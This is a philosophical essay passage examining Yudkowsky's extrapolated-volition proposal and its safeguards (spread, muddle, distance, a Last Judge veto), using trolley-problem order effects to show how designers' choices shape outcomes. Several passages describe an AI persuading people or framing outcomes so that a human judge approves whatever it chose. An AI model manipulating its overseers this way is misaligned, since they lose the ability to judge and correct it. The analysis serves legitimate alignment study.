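Many participants may have noticed a reversal and kept quiet, but a system that waits for objections fails in the same way whether Fred doesn't see the error or sees it and says nothing. The dispute over whether people really miss the swaps matters more for how to improve the check. If people keep quiet out of politeness or because they trust the experimenter over their own memory, it should help to tell them that the system makes mistakes, give them an easy way to object, and ask how confident they are, since participants in Rieznik and colleagues' experiment may have reported low confidence in some of the altered answers. If people don't notice, they need something to compare the conclusion with, such as the opposite conclusion and the best reasons for it.

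Participants in the survey were checking a record of what they had said and had no reason to expect a false answer, but someone reading a system's prediction of what she would think after years of reflection knows that it is a prediction. Nobody has tested whether she would examine it more critically or defer to it because the system knows so much more than she does.

Fred's approval is weaker evidence for a conclusion if it comes after a long explanation. If a conclusion surprises him, the system will have to explain its reasons, and an AI that explains well can change his mind whether or not the conclusion follows from his own views. In the persuasion study, nearly half of the opponents moved to the AI's side within 15 minutes. If Fred would approve of either the conclusion or its opposite after hearing the case for it, his approval is no evidence for either. A better test would have an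 independent party present both conclusions without revealing which one the system chose, although the order of presentation could still affect his answer.

### Spread, muddle and the last judge

Yudkowsky saw that the programmers' choices would "make huge differences", and he proposed several ways to limit the harm, including two measures he calls spread and muddle. Spread is high when a person's extrapolated wish is unpredictable, as when there is a 30 percent chance that she will want a banana tomorrow. Muddle measures inconsistency, as in his example of someone who wouldn't want the banana if she got it but would complain if she didn't. When spread and muddle together are too large, the AI "does not guess". It leaves the problem open and calls a programmer, or it shuts down.

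A system that ran Drop and Switch in both orders and got different answers would report that there was nothing definite to act on, which is the right kind of response to an order effect. But it would find the disagreement only if it ran both orders. In Yudkowsky's account, spread comes from chance events, unknown facts and calculations that are too hard. A designer who wants the measure of spread to reflect leverage has to add the system's own choices to that list, then decide which orders and wordings to include and how much disagreement is too much.

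Muddle may not capture the problem at all. The person with the banana is unhappy whichever way things go, but someone whose view of Switch depends on order could be content either way. If she starts with Push, she finds it obvious that diverting the trolley is wrong, and if she starts with Switch, she finds it obvious that it is not. The conflict appears only when someone compares the two judgments.

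A third measure, distance, is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as she is now. At a short distance, she would readily agree once she heard the explanation, and at a long distance, she would find the wish incomprehensible. Yudkowsky would let distant wishes block actions more easily than direct new ones. That caution makes sense for strange conclusions but helps less with malleable ones, because if a person would readily accept either of two opposite verdicts, both are at a short distance.

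Holding back also has drawbacks when there is no neutral option. If the system declines to choose between the two programs in the disease problem, all 600 people die, which is worse than either program under both usual wordings. In Switch, declining to decide means letting the trolley continue.

Yudkowsky would permit a limited search for a procedure that makes people's wishes agree, provided that it tries few alternatives (he mentions two orders of evaluation, as opposed to all of them), looks only for agreement, and stops at the first result that is good enough. Applied to the trolley figures, even a search that looks only for agreement would favor one moral view over another. For Drop and Switch, people agree more when Drop comes first, and 70 percent then say the cases are equivalent. For Push and Switch, people agree more when Switch comes first, and 76 percent then say the cases are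 not equivalent. Using these orders would lead to the conclusion that pushing someone is worse than diverting a trolley but dropping someone through a trap door is not. That conclusion fits a principle about bodily contact and contradicts the Doctrine of Double Effect. Real extrapolated wishes may not resemble these first reactions, but the same thing could happen with any judgments that depend on order.

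If the whole approach failed, Yudkowsky would allow the programmers about three attempts at a different design, which he equates to 1.6 bits (log₂ 3) of influence over the future. That is tiny compared with everything an AI might decide, but the answer to a yes-or-no question is only one bit. If each design independently had a 30 percent chance of producing the answer the programmers would like, the chance that at least one of three would do so is 1 − 0.7³, or 66 percent. With sixteen designs, a number he warns against, it is 99.7 percent. His limit therefore restricts the programmers' influence over the future as a whole much more than their influence over any particular question they care about.

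Yudkowsky's last safeguard is a person he calls the Last Judge, chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who looks at the predicted outcome before the AI acts and can only approve or veto it. He was unsure whether the judge would be necessary, and he asked whether the past should have a veto over the future. Many American abolitionists of 1800 would have been glad to learn that slavery had ended but appalled to learn that black and white people could marry, so a judge with their views might have rejected a better world.

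A single judge would probably catch a monstrous outcome, because it looks bad however someone describes it. Outcomes that seem acceptable under one description and objectionable under another are harder to judge. Someone has to decide what the judge sees first and in what words, and if the AI decides, the judge faces the most persuasive advocate available. If the programmers may try again after each refusal, repeated vetoes can also steer the outcome, so the limit on attempts matters here too.

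### Who decides how to idealise?

These proposals rest on the philosophical view that what is valuable for a person is whatever she would value after an ideal process of reflection. On this view, there is no independent answer to discover, so what is valuable for her depends on which process counts as ideal. Critics argue that this cannot be settled satisfactorily by appeal to the facts, to her present attitudes, or to the attitudes she would have once idealised.

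Appealing to the facts means giving a person complete information and seeing what they want. This works for Fred and the boxes but, as with SuperReasoner, facts alone may not settle how he weighs a rule against killing against the number of people who would die if he followed it. Perhaps a year in an emergency ward would make him more willing to sacrifice one person for five, and a year nursing a dying friend would make him less willing. Complete information includes both years, and his final view might depend on which came first. A being with all the relevant information would also be so unlike Fred that he could reasonably wonder why its opinion should count as his.

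The second approach is to use whatever process the person now endorses. But people can be as torn about how to reflect as they are about trolley problems, and some would endorse a bad process, such as one that never exposes them to an opposing argument. It also seems wrong to treat their current view of the process as final. If a method Fred trusts implied that he should give up something he cherished, he might sensibly begin to doubt the method.

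Asking which process the idealised person would endorse is circular, because we have to idealise her by some process before we can ask. The question also rules out very little, because many processes produce people who approve of them, as some forms of brainwashing presumably would. A woman who began with Push and came to condemn all such killing may think it was wise to begin there, since it made her face what killing someone involves. If she had begun with Switch, she might have thought it wise to start with a clear rescue.

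If the critics are right, part of what looks like discovering a person's values is choosing them. That need not be alarming when she makes the choices herself, and "leverage" refers only to the part that someone else chooses for her.

One reply is that people can reduce the influence of the system's own choices by endorsing a procedure in advance. If Fred says he always wants to see both wordings, or to consider the simpler case first, his values settle the matter and not the designer's. He could still be mistaken, as critics point out, but he can be mistaken about anything, and most people would rather live with their own mistakes about how to think than with a stranger's preferences. In practice, though, few people have views about such procedures, and the views they give when asked may depend on how the question is worded.

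In a more modest version, the person approves one small improvement at a time, such as more sleep, better information or a conversation with a critic, and each improved self approves the next improvement. Every step is then close enough for her to judge. But small steps can add up to a large change that no one approved as a whole. In Wiegmann and colleagues' series of five trolley cases, the starting point influenced people's judgments even though the steps were small.

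Another reply is that a person can accept more than one outcome. Fred's possible reflective selves may disagree about Switch but still agree that the agent should not kill five people to save one, or torture anyone for fun. A system could act on the judgments they share, much as Bernheim and Rangel's rule keeps only the rankings that hold in every frame. Where the selves disagree, Yudkowsky is content with any of several end points that are each good by their own standards, as long as the world is a nice place to live.

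Whether Fred should be content to let the designer's choice decide depends on the question. If his possible selves differ over which of two pleasant cities to live in, he loses little. If they differ over whether an AI may kill one person to save five, he may regard one of the outcomes as a grave wrong, and the person who might be killed also has a stake in the outcome.

Fred may also care how the choice is made. Yudkowsky notes that a bird chirping outside the programmers' window could also influence the future, and he jokes about rolling dice to set the program's random numbers and then auctioning the dice. If a coin toss decides whether Fred sees Switch or Drop first, the order may still determine his conclusion, and the range of conclusions he could reach is just as wide, but no designer can pick the order for the conclusion it produces.
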